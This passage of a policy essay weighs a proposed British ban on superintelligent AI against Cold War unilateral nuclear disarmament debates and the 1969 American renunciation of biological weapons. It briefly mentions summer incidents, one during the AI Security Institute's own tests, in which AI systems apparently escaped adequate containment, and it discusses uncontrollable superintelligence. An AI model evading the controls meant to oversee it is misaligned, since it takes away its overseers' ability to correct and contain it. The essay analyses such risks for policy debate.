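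The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that the British debate matters more for moving AI safety from technology policy into national security than for its chance of producing a ban. Governments accept higher economic costs when they think national security is at stake. The draft bill would speed up this shift by giving its main powers to the Home Secretary, who is responsible for the police and counter-terrorism.

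### The letter and the government's refusal

The 70-odd MPs and peers who wrote to Burnham on 11 September in support of the bill also asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing". They made up roughly one in twenty members of the two houses. Stan reports that they included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service and members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties. Fortune (2026) reports that by July more than 125 lawmakers had backed a milder demand, that the government recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security.

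The government had already refused to support the bill before the letter arrived. On the day the bill was introduced, Figueiredo (2026) reported the refusal in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, adding that ministers were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. The government had taken a similar position in February, when Lord Leong told peers that it would legislate where necessary without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

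Narayan makes the fullest case for this position in his statement. He wants Britain to develop the most advanced AI as well as use it. He also argues that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents. If he is right, the incidents are a reason for better containment, not for a ban. But one of them happened at AISI during its own tests. If the government's specialists lacked adequate controls, it is hard to be confident that every company will have them.

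He also argues that no country can address the risks alone. That is a good reason to doubt that a British ban would be enough, but it applies equally to the measures he prefers. The government has committed £115 million to AI biosecurity and a team to respond to incidents, and neither programme can stop a foreign laboratory from losing control of a system. If national measures are worthwhile when they reduce part of the risk, a national ban should be judged the same way.

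Burnham's concern grew during the autumn. On 30 November he read MPs a letter from AISI, which believed, with high uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. He now wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors.

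Burnham's principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" would rule out much of what Sobel wants to ban. They disagree partly about means, since Burnham proposes international standards and Sobel a criminal law. The deeper disagreement is about whether anyone can control a superintelligence. Narayan said in October that Britain was entering "the age of superintelligence" and must build machines that leave humans in charge, according to LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*. ControlAI thinks nobody knows how to build such a machine. If Narayan is right, the bill would forbid a machine that could be made safe, but only if that machine also met the bill's test of danger to the state.

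Some politicians who share the campaigners' alarm also reject a ban. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, has called for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

### The bill and the debate in Parliament

Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its general principles, for 13 November. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time. Mondaq expected this one to make little progress without the government's support. It is unclear whether MPs reached the bill that day. The plans Burnham announced at the end of the month did not include a ban.

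The Commons held a separate debate on 19 November, led by Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. Such a debate can put pressure on ministers but cannot change the law. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had announced it for 26 October, but Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* gives the November date. It was the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, according to Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*. Lake said beforehand that he would call for limits on "runaway machine intelligence", binding rules for the most powerful systems and British leadership at the G20.

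It is hard to know how much the campaign influenced Burnham. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thinks it took the attack on the benefits department and the AISI letter to get Burnham "truly exercised". The bill may have made it easier for him to act by making his proposals look moderate.

### What a ban could do in a country that does not lead

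The bill would most directly affect work done in Britain, above all at Google DeepMind. Under the draft, an offence takes place in the United Kingdom if a substantial part of the technical, computational or organisational work happens there. If researchers in London designed a forbidden system and Google trained it in American data centres, a British court could still treat the design work as substantial. But Google could move the designers to California, since the draft exempts work done wholly abroad.

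Hunt reports in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined. A British ban would not meet that condition, because it would restrict his London staff but not his American competitors.

Britain has less influence over inputs. With a register of computing customers, the government could see who was using British data centres, but developers train most frontier models elsewhere. Britain's most valuable input may be the processor designs that the Cambridge company Arm licenses to chipmakers, and the draft does not restrict their sale abroad. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands have far more control over advanced chips and the machines that make them.

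The UK's expertise is a greater strength. AISI's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report. But AISI depends on companies sharing their models voluntarily. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model in September, and a law that threatened developers with life imprisonment could make others reluctant to share theirs. British inspectors could demand access to a system in London, but not to one in San Francisco. AISI's knowledge would help verify any treaty, so losing access to companies' models could weaken the diplomacy that the ban is supposed to support.

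A more ambitious argument is that a British ban would set an example for other countries. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should first prohibit superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition to prohibit it worldwide. British campaigners against nuclear weapons also hoped that other countries would follow Britain's example. A government that has banned superintelligence at home can ask others to do the same without seeming to want an advantage. It can also show them a working law, with inspectors and definitions that courts have tested.

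An example persuades more when it requires a sacrifice, however, and American or Chinese officials could reply that Britain had given up something it was unlikely to build first. Britain might lose DeepMind's research, which makes the sacrifice more convincing but the ban harder to pass. Burnham is already seeking an agreement without a ban. The Week quotes a comparison with Harold Macmillan, the prime minister who acted as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. Britain kept its own nuclear weapons while Macmillan did this, so a mediator does not always have to give up the weapon first.

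The draft would at least force later governments to keep seeking a worldwide prohibition. Ministers would have to hold or co-host a ministerial meeting in each half of the year and report annually to Parliament. But the duty is only to seek an agreement, so a reluctant government could satisfy it with meetings that made no progress. Trump's opposition to international controls is a bigger obstacle to an agreement.

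Other parliaments might also copy the bill. AISI is a precedent, since Sobel says it inspired similar bodies in the United States and China. But a research institute is cheap and restricts nobody, so a ban would probably spread more slowly. The Sanders and Casar bill is the closest counterpart abroad. Miotti, ControlAI's founder, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group has shared a separate draft with congressional offices of both American parties.

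### Whether laboratories would leave

Critics can argue that the ban would barely change the global risk and would drive laboratories out of Britain. Narayan, the AI minister, makes part of this case in LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*. He told Times Radio on 2 December that he was "incredibly worried" about extinction, but that Britain could reduce the risks in the long term only by building AI at home, "shaped by our values". Otherwise, he said, it would depend on companies elsewhere, as it did in the last wave of technology.

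The risk that companies would move abroad is a serious objection because the bill exempts work done outside Britain. A company could escape the law by moving and continue its research, while Britain would lose jobs, tax revenue and the power to inspect the work. It is uncertain how many researchers would leave, but the American limits on stem cell research offer some evidence.

Hosting a laboratory does not by itself give Britain control over it. Google owns DeepMind and can decide where to train and release its models. British values would reliably shape the work only through British law, and the government has not introduced the binding rules for the most powerful models that Labour promised in its manifesto. Moving the research abroad would increase the global risk if the researchers worked faster or less carefully there, but it might reduce the risk if some of them stayed in Britain and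 did something else.

ControlAI calls the domestic ban "a first step toward an international agreement". The draft would also require ministers to plan for an ASI built abroad, including how to keep essential services running, and to rehearse the plans every six months.

If no other country followed, Britain would still gain these plans, the inspections and the power to halt a dangerous system in a British data centre. Parliament could legislate for all of these without the ban. It could also make the ban conditional on similar laws in the United States and China, which would give laboratories less reason to leave. But Britain would then be waiting for those countries to act first, and would not set the example that Browne wants.

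## Unilateral nuclear disarmament and the British debate over it

British politicians argued for thirty years over whether Britain should give up its nuclear weapons as an example to other countries or wait for them to act. Supporters of unilateral disarmament wanted Britain to go first, and usually wanted to close the American nuclear bases there too. "Unilateral disarmament" became an insult after the Labour Party promised the policy at two general elections and lost both, and critics who apply the phrase to a ban on superintelligence mean it as an insult.

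### Giving up everything or taking a first step

"The Case for Unilateral Disarmament", by the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm in *Daedalus*' *Arms Control* (1960), separates two proposals that people often confuse. In complete unilateral disarmament, a country unconditionally dismantles its whole military establishment. In the limited version, an idea of the psychologist Charles Osgood, a country takes a small step alone and expects its rival to match it. Fromm's examples included stopping nuclear tests, evacuating a military base and sharing scientific information. Each step had to carry some risk, but not enough to cripple the country if the Soviet Union did nothing.

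The United States would take these steps without requiring a guaranteed Soviet concession. *Unilateral initiatives*, a 1965 article, counts a first step as genuine only if the state does not then demand something in return.

Fromm believed in complete disarmament and argued for it, though he thought neither superpower would accept it soon. He expected deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate) to fail sooner or later. Even if it worked, he thought, decades under the threat of annihilation would make people too callous to care about the freedoms that the weapons supposedly defended. He also thought that if either superpower disarmed, it would remove the main cause of war, which was each side's fear of an attack by the other.

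Fromm also doubted that Soviet leaders had much to gain from conquest. He argued that a 2 or 3% rise in productivity would benefit them more than any captured territory. They would need tanks to hold down the workers of Western Europe, and using them might set off revolts in their own satellite states. If they invaded anyway, the population could resist, with or without rifles. Fromm admitted that all of this might be wrong, and claimed only that the arms race was much more likely to destroy civilisation.

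The weak point is his trust in the Soviet leaders. He considered them sane enough to be predictable, unlike Hitler, but a country that disarms completely also has to trust their successors. Donald Brennan, a mathematician writing in the same issue of *Daedalus*, pointed out that a policy might keep people alive without preserving their political independence or standard of living.

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Halperin argued that enemies should cooperate to make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for, whether or not they ended up with fewer weapons. On this view, a country can sometimes make both sides safer by building a weapon. A missile submarine is hard to find, so its owner has no need to fire early for fear of losing it, and the enemy has less reason to expect a surprise attack. The nearest equivalent in AI may be spending more on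 containing models under test, which protects the country that does it whatever China does.

A ban on ASI fits neither of Fromm's categories neatly. The country would give up one technology entirely and indefinitely, but it would keep its army, its nuclear deterrent and most existing AI. Whether the ban would cripple the country depends on what a rival could do with its own ASI.

### CND and the Labour Party

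The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) held its first public meeting in London in February 1958, a few months after Britain tested its first true hydrogen bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was its president. At Easter, thousands of people marched from London to Aldermaston, where Britain designs its warheads.

The campaigners' best hope of changing policy was the Labour Party, then in opposition, but its leaders resisted. Aneurin Bevan, the hero of the party's left, had already told the 1957 conference that renouncing the bomb would send a British foreign secretary "naked into the conference chamber". In 1959 the leadership instead proposed a "non-nuclear club", under which Britain would give up its weapons if every other country except the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to acquire any. France, the most important prospective member, tested a bomb in February 1960,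 before the club existed.

In October 1960, Labour's conference at Scarborough narrowly voted for unilateral nuclear disarmament, with the support of several large trade unions. The party's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, promised to "fight and fight and fight again" to reverse the decision, and a year later the Blackpool conference reversed it by a comfortable margin. Labour returned to government in 1964 under Harold Wilson, who had criticised the purchase of American Polaris missiles while in opposition but kept them once in office.

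The policy came back after 1979, when NATO decided to station American cruise missiles in Europe, including some in Britain. Margaret Thatcher then ordered Trident to replace Polaris. CND grew to roughly 100,000 members, and Michael Foot, one of its founders, became Labour leader in 1980. The party's 1983 manifesto promised to cancel Trident, refuse the cruise missiles and adopt a non-nuclear defence policy within one parliament. It also proposed to include Polaris in international negotiations, which left it unclear whether Britain would scrap the Polaris missiles or bargain with them. James Callaghan, the last Labour prime minister, publicly opposed giving them up without getting anything in return.

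Labour won 28% of the vote, its worst share since 1918. Neil Kinnock, also a unilateralist, replaced Foot and fought the 1987 election on a clearer promise to decommission Polaris, cancel Trident and spend the money on conventional forces. During the campaign he suggested that an occupied Britain could make itself ungovernable, an answer much like Fromm's. The Conservatives responded with a poster of a British soldier with his hands raised in surrender. Labour lost again, though its share rose to 31%.

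Defence was only one reason for Labour's defeats in 1983 and 1987. By the 1983 election, the party had recently split and Thatcher had won the Falklands War. But polls throughout the decade found that most voters, including many who disliked the cruise missiles, wanted Britain to keep nuclear weapons while other countries had them. Kinnock dropped unilateralism in 1989, telling the party's executive that foreign leaders he had met could not understand why Britain would give up its weapons for nothing in return. By then the cruise missiles were already being removed under the 1987 treaty between Reagan and Gorbachev, the kind of agreement that unilateralists had said could not be reached.

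Britain never tried unilateral nuclear disarmament because supporters of the policy never controlled a government. Labour governed for about eleven of the years between CND's foundation and Kinnock's retreat from unilateralism, always under leaders who kept the bomb.

### What campaigners expected from Britain's example

Campaigners hoped that British disarmament would stop the bomb from spreading to countries that did not yet have it, since Britain could hardly ask others to abstain while insisting that it needed the bomb for its own safety. This was more realistic than hoping that the superpowers would disarm because Britain had, which few campaigners expected. They also believed that Britain would be a less likely target without nuclear bases, even if no other country disarmed.

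When Kinnock visited Moscow in 1984, Konstantin Chernenko told him that if Britain scrapped its missiles, the Soviet Union would destroy an equal number of its own and stop aiming nuclear weapons at British territory. The offer is some evidence that a rival will match a first step. But Britain had only 64 Polaris missiles, so the Soviet Union could have kept nearly all of its arsenal and benefited from a dispute within NATO.

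The historian A. J. P. Taylor, one of CND's best-known speakers, later concluded that the movement had been wrong to think Britain was still a great power whose example would affect the rest of the world. His judgement is plausible but untested. The nearest test is South Africa, which secretly dismantled its six bombs around 1990 and disclosed this in 1993. No other nuclear state followed. But South Africa faced no nuclear-armed enemy and its white government was about to hand over power, so its leaders gave up much less security than Britain's would have.

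A disarmed Britain could also have expected American protection if it stayed in NATO, although CND voted in 1960 for Britain to leave. Britain would be in a similar position under Sobel's bill, since American companies would continue to build advanced AI and Britain might continue to buy it. Sanders and Casar cannot count on a friendly country having better AI than the United States. The debate over British disarmament is therefore a better guide to Sobel's bill than to the American one.

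### Lackey's comparison of the risks

The philosopher Douglas Lackey argued in "Missiles and Morals" (*Philosophy and Public Affairs*, 1982) that unilateral disarmament by the United States would save lives. According to his later summary in *Immoral Risks* (Lackey 1985), he compared the most likely nuclear war under deterrence, in which both sides fire, with the most likely one after American disarmament, in which only the Soviet Union does. He estimated that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people.

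If a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States would kill *N* people and a two-sided war would kill fifteen times as many, the expected number of deaths is 15*pN* under deterrence and *qN* after disarmament, where *p* is the chance of the two-sided war under deterrence and *q* is the chance of the one-sided attack after disarmament. Deterrence reduces expected deaths only if *q* is more than fifteen times *p*.

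If the chance of war under deterrence is 2% over some period, deterrence does better only if a disarmed country would face more than a 30% chance of attack, fifteen times as high. If the chance of war under deterrence is 7%, deterrence cannot do better, because fifteen times 7% is 105% and no probability can exceed 100%. Lackey did not believe that disarming would increase the danger fifteenfold, so he concluded that deterrence failed the test.

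The argument requires only the ratio between *p* and *q*, not their actual values, which makes it harder to dismiss than most calculations about nuclear war. But it counts only deaths. Suppose a one-sided attack would kill 10 million people and has a 10% chance of happening. Disarmament then results in 1 million expected deaths, compared with 3 million for deterrence at a 2% chance of war. Now add a 50% chance that the Soviet Union dominates the disarmed country without attacking it, and suppose people consider this as bad as 5 million deaths. The expected harm from disarmament rises to the equivalent of 3.5 million deaths, making deterrence the better option. Lackey had discussed nuclear blackmail in the original article, but he regarded lives as the main thing to count.

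How bad domination would be depends partly on personal preference. The British philosopher Anthony Kenny doubted that many people sincerely preferred death to Soviet rule. He wrote in *The Logic of Deterrence* that the people of Warsaw were already suffering what the West would suffer if it surrendered to Soviet blackmail, and he did not think many of them would choose a nuclear attack instead.

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka had argued in 1980 that expected-value calculations are unsuited to this choice because nobody has reliable probabilities to put into them. He proposed that when one policy risks a terrible disaster and the other carries a higher risk of a lesser one, a government should, roughly, choose the policy with the best chance of avoiding disaster altogether. Kavka thought domination after disarming was more likely than war under deterrence, so his rule favoured keeping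 the weapons.

*Philosophy and Public Affairs* published two critical replies to Lackey in the summer of 1983. In one, Kavka set out his doubts about unilateral disarmament. There are good reasons to doubt it even if one counts only lives. A disarmed United States might start to rearm during a crisis and tempt the Soviet Union to strike before the rearmament was complete, or West Germany and Japan might build bombs because they had lost American protection. Either would weaken Lackey's assumption that a war after disarmament would be one-sided.

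In the other reply, Russell Hardin compared unilateral disarmament with mutual disarmament, an option that Lackey's two-way comparison leaves out. If a country's weapons help it obtain a treaty, they have value beyond deterrence, which it loses by disarming first. But if no treaty is coming, the country risks war every year it waits. Lackey answered both critics in *Disarmament Revisited* (1983) and repeated the fifteen-to-one comparison two years later.

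McMahan (1986) reached a similar conclusion without using the number fifteen. He argued that a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely. The increase must not be much larger than the reduction, and the policy must have no other serious drawbacks. Disarmament that removed a 2% chance of nuclear war would pass this test if it added three percentage points to the chance of domination, and fail if it added fifty. Kavka's rule would reject disarmament in both cases. The two principles conflict only when the probabilities are close. Otherwise, the answer depends on how likely the rival is to exploit its advantage, and American legislators considering a ban on superintelligence face the same question about China.

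### Whether it matters that someone else will do it

Some unilateralists thought it wrong to threaten millions of civilians with death, even if the Soviet Union did the same, and their case did not depend on probabilities. The usual reply is that if one country does not build a weapon, another will. Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, examined this excuse in the case of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. A hired killer could use the same excuse, yet it is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts only by their consequences.

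Glover first dealt with people who say that their own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal a different villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. He concluded that when a harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it.

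This reasoning counts against a country that adds to the danger from ASI. The weapons scientist has a better excuse than the bandits, because if he refuses, someone else takes the job and the total harm stays the same. An American ASI project would usually add to the danger, since China would presumably run its own project either way. The scientist's excuse applies only where a ban moves the work abroad without reducing it.

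Glover thought that a scientist's refusal to work on weapons could have useful side effects even if someone else would do the work. The scientist could take up better research and campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. His colleagues might think less of the field. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less", and that one refusal can make the next easier, which he called a spiral. But he admitted that these effects depend on who refuses. People would notice a refusal by Bertrand Russell, but not one by an obscure scientist. Similarly, a refusal by the United States would get far more attention than one by Britain.

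Glover rejected the popular reply "What if everyone did that?" He argued that a state that considered only what would happen if all states disarmed would decide to disarm, and might be annihilated because no other state did. He did not dispute that this would be noble, but thought the state would have stopped judging by consequences.

*Ethical Theory Spring 2021*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, mentions what Glover called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist who urged people to take no part in lies even if lies ruled the world. A government could apply this principle to superintelligence and refuse to let a catastrophe come from its own country. That position is honourable but hard to hold if the refusal makes the catastrophe more likely. Kavka argued in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* that any reasonable ethics must give weight to consequences, especially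 when the stakes are enormous.

Lackey later made a moral argument that holds up better. He counted 1.6 billion people in the five nuclear states of 1985, a third of the world's population. The other two thirds shared the danger of a nuclear war but could not impose a similar danger in return. He calculated that if a nuclear winter killed 200 million people outside the United States, American drivers would need 10,000 years to kill as many at their usual rate of 20,000 a year. He asked whether anyone could believe that deterrence would last that long without a catastrophe. Developers of ASI also impose a risk on people in nearly every country, most of whom have no say in it. A state that stops building ASI is no longer responsible for imposing that risk, even if its rivals carry on.

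### Superintelligence and the bomb

Leahy and Alfour do not count giving up ASI as disarmament because an uncontrollable ASI would protect no one, whereas a nuclear deterrent protects its owner while it sits unused in a submarine.

Lackey favoured disarming partly because a one-sided war would kill far fewer people than a two-sided one, but an ASI out of control could kill everyone whether Americans or Chinese had built it. Supporters of a ban in one country therefore can't argue that it would make the disaster smaller. They have to show that it would make the disaster less likely, without relying on the fifteen-to-one ratio.

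Fear also explains less of the AI race than it did of the arms race. Fromm expected the Soviet Union to relax once it no longer felt threatened, since it had little to gain from conquest. A Chinese company would want a more capable model even if it didn't fear the United States, because it can sell one. An American ban would remove a military reason for China to hurry but leave the commercial one, and might strengthen it by removing competitors.

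Critics have a stronger case if someone can control an ASI. Nuclear weapons led to a stalemate because each side could still retaliate after an attack. The owner of a controlled ASI might find its rivals' submarines, disable their command systems or improve its own technology too quickly for anyone else to catch up. A country that had banned ASI would face something worse than the Soviet domination in Kavka's argument, because it might have no chance to recover.

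The American nuclear monopoly is a reason to doubt that dominance would follow automatically. Only the United States had the bomb from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and built its own bomb during that period. But American leaders had few bombs for most of that time and were reluctant to use them. An ASI could work for its owner every day without killing anyone, so the owner would have fewer reasons to hold back from using it.

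An ASI ban would also be harder to reverse than nuclear disarmament. A state that scraps its warheads still has its physicists and reactors, and could probably rebuild a small arsenal within a few years. The philosopher James Sterba, replying to Lackey, argued for keeping a nuclear force that could survive an attack, so that a state could threaten retaliation later if it had to. A country that bans ASI but keeps its data centres and researchers has a similar reserve, and could repeal the ban if a rival came close, though it would need to notice in time. But if its leaders still believed that ASI was uncontrollable, they would have little reason to expect that building one would protect them.

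Britain's debate was about weapons it already had, whereas nobody has yet built an ASI. The American argument over the hydrogen bomb is a closer precedent in that respect. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised the government not to develop the hydrogen bomb. Most of them hoped the United States could limit war by its example, and thought existing atomic bombs would be enough to deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Truman rejected the advice. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of comparable design in 1955.

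Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, American restraint would not have persuaded the Soviet Union to hold back. Herbert York, a former director of an American weapons laboratory, thought restraint would have been safe anyway, because the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and caught up before the difference mattered. Supporters of a ban could apply York's argument to an uncontrollable ASI, which would give a rival no advantage, but applying it to a controllable one would be risky because its owner might be able to stop everyone else from building another.

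## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

Twenty years after Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, President Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for any other country to do the same. On 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would never use them, would dispose of its stocks and would confine its research to defence. Within three years the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries had signed a treaty banning them, but Soviet leaders had also secretly approved a huge expansion of their own biological weapons programme.

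Supporters and critics of acting first can both use this history. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) examines how the administration reached its decision and some of the unintended consequences. *The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn, 2012) covers the Soviet side in some 900 pages.

### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

Biological weapons spread microbes that cause disease in people, animals or crops. The American arsenal included anthrax and tularaemia to kill people, three other agents to disable them, and two fungi to ruin wheat and rice, according to the National Defense University's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*.

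Nixon ordered a review soon after taking office, and it found little use for biological weapons. An infected soldier can keep fighting for days before he falls ill, and nobody can be sure how far the disease will spread. The staff of the National Security Council concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". To retaliate with them, the United States would have to notice that it was under attack, strike back and then wait for the enemy to fall ill. In an all-out nuclear war, biological weapons would probably be redundant.

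Nixon was blunter with William Safire, the speechwriter who drafted his announcement. In *Iraqi Germs Cannot Be Ignored*, Safire recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Safire called the decision a bow to the "unilateral-disarmament crowd", but Nixon's reasoning had little in common with CND's, since he was relying on nuclear weapons instead.

The review's report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), also set out the case for keeping biological weapons. It said they might deter a biological attack and were a cheap hedge against surprise. If the United States closed its production plant, it would need two to three years to make useful quantities again. But the existing arsenal was hardly ready for war, with eight aircraft spray devices and no missiles to deliver the agents.

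The Pentagon had insisted that the country needed biological weapons to match the Soviet Union, according to Time's *Defense*. By autumn 1969, however, the defence secretary's office was recommending only defensive research, and every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed. Nixon could overrule the generals with the support of their civilian superiors.

Nixon may also have wanted to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a "poor man's atomic bomb". Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* finds this explanation plausible and adds that the message that biological weapons were useless was misleading, because secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a massive scale. If that is right, biological weapons were of little value only to a country that already had nuclear weapons. A state without nuclear weapons had much more to gain from a cheap way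 to threaten a city, so the United States benefited if everyone came to regard biological weapons as useless.

Public pressure mattered too. The officials mentioned a series of accidents since early 1968. Thousands of sheep died that year near an Army test site for nerve agents in Utah. Critics at home and abroad also attacked the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon unilaterally gave up the weapons his advisers considered useless but kept those they valued, including tear gas and herbicides. American forces had used 1,600 tons of one tear gas in Vietnam in the previous 18 months, and commanders found it increasingly effective. He also kept about 30,000 tons of lethal chemical agents for retaliation, promising only not to use them first.

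### What the United States destroyed and what it kept

The announcement did not mention toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce. The Army had developed two, including botulinum toxin, and could have reclassified them as chemical weapons. Members of Congress noticed the gap, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued for closing it. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits him with Nixon's decision in February 1970 to renounce toxins as well. Toxins cannot start an epidemic, so the fear of uncontrollable disease did not apply to them. But a clear rule had to cover them, because other countries would have had trouble believing an American renunciation that let the same laboratories keep making botulinum toxin.

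The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the production facilities. Much of Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the programme, became a cancer research institute. Defensive work on vaccines and protective equipment continued there, but it was not clearly separate from offensive work. The classified order that put the policy into effect, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where defence required it. An ASI ban would need a similar exemption for researchers who study dangerous abilities to guard against them, and inspectors would have to trust or verify the researchers' stated purpose.

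Not everyone in Nixon's government followed his order. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which one of its scientists had kept without permission. The quantity was too small to matter in a war, but it had gone unnoticed for five years even though the president wanted it destroyed.

### From a British draft to the Biological Weapons Convention

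Britain had already abandoned its offensive programme when it proposed a treaty on biological weapons in July 1969. The Soviet Union and most other members of the disarmament conference in Geneva wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together. In his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon said that only Canada had supported the British draft so far, and announced American support for it. The Soviet Union changed its position in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

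This sequence is awkward for Britons who hope their country can lead by example on superintelligence. Britain gave up its biological weapons first and drafted a treaty, but it won over only one ally until a superpower gave up its own weapons. Still, the British draft was ready when the Americans wanted one, and preparing such a text is a useful role for a middle-sized country.

The Convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use, and according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Soviet Union treated the Protocol as a promise not to use them first. But the Convention had no inspectors. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) told a congressional hearing that the American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British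 draft. American officials in 1969, however, had described that draft as having no on-site verification, only UN investigations of complaints. Under the final text, complaints go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The interdepartmental report warned Nixon that a country relying on its own intelligence could not detect violations. It also argued that if the United States was going to limit itself to research anyway, signing an agreement would leave it in no more danger than having none. That reasoning is sound for a country that has already decided to stop, because it gives up nothing more by accepting a rival's unverified promise, even if that promise is worth little.

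On the favourable reading of 1969, the United States gave up a weapon it did not want and helped create a lasting norm. The U.S. Department of State calls the renunciation a "unilateral decision" meant to clear the way for Senate approval of both the Geneva Protocol and the new Biological Weapons Convention. The Senate did not approve them until the end of 1974. The Convention came into force in March 1975, and more than 180 states now belong to it. No government openly claims a right to biological weapons, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons and most of them say so.

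The norm has affected what governments admit more than what they do. Safire's 1995 column describes how UN inspectors investigated 39 tons of bacterial growth medium that Iraq had bought in 1988, and could account for 22 tons. Iraq had signed the Convention in 1972, though it did not ratify it until 1991, and the American example evidently did not convince Saddam Hussein that biological weapons were useless.

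### The secret Soviet programme

According to Leitenberg, no other country had a biological weapons programme when the Soviet Union began its own in 1928. The Central Committee of the Communist Party approved an expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, a few months before Soviet diplomats signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the expanded programme as by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

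The Soviet programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some facilities belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, a new organisation that passed for civilian. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start production if a major war with the United States seemed near, and within a year of the order they could have begun making thousands of tons of agents. Scientists used new methods of molecular genetics to make microbes that could resist antibiotics and evade vaccines. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems, though its stockpiles still consisted of ordinary strains.

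Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union had put biological weapons on intercontinental missiles. Soviet bombers could not deliver germs to any part of the United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were Western Europe and China. America's allies therefore bore most of the risk added by its renunciation.

The first strong sign of the programme came in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson at first thought the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and showed that the victims had been downwind of a military plant.

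In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British officials raised it with Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed and promised to end it, but he left the same military officials in charge. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

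In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, Nixon had promised that American intelligence services would keep watch so that an enemy who ignored "these rational restraints" could not take the United States by surprise. But nearly 18 years passed between the Central Committee's decision and the defection. Critics used the episode to argue against later disarmament. When President George H. W. Bush promised in 1991 to destroy America's chemical weapons, the Heritage Foundation's *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms* cited Soviet violations of the Convention and urged him to keep a small stockpile.

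### Whether the Soviet Union would have done the same anyway

The timing suggests that Soviet leaders took advantage of American restraint. Leitenberg and his co-authors date the start of the "modern" Soviet programme to 1970, the year after Nixon's announcement, and the Central Committee approved the expansion after the United States began destroying its stocks. Soviet planners could have seen a chance to monopolise a weapon that their strongest rival had just abandoned.

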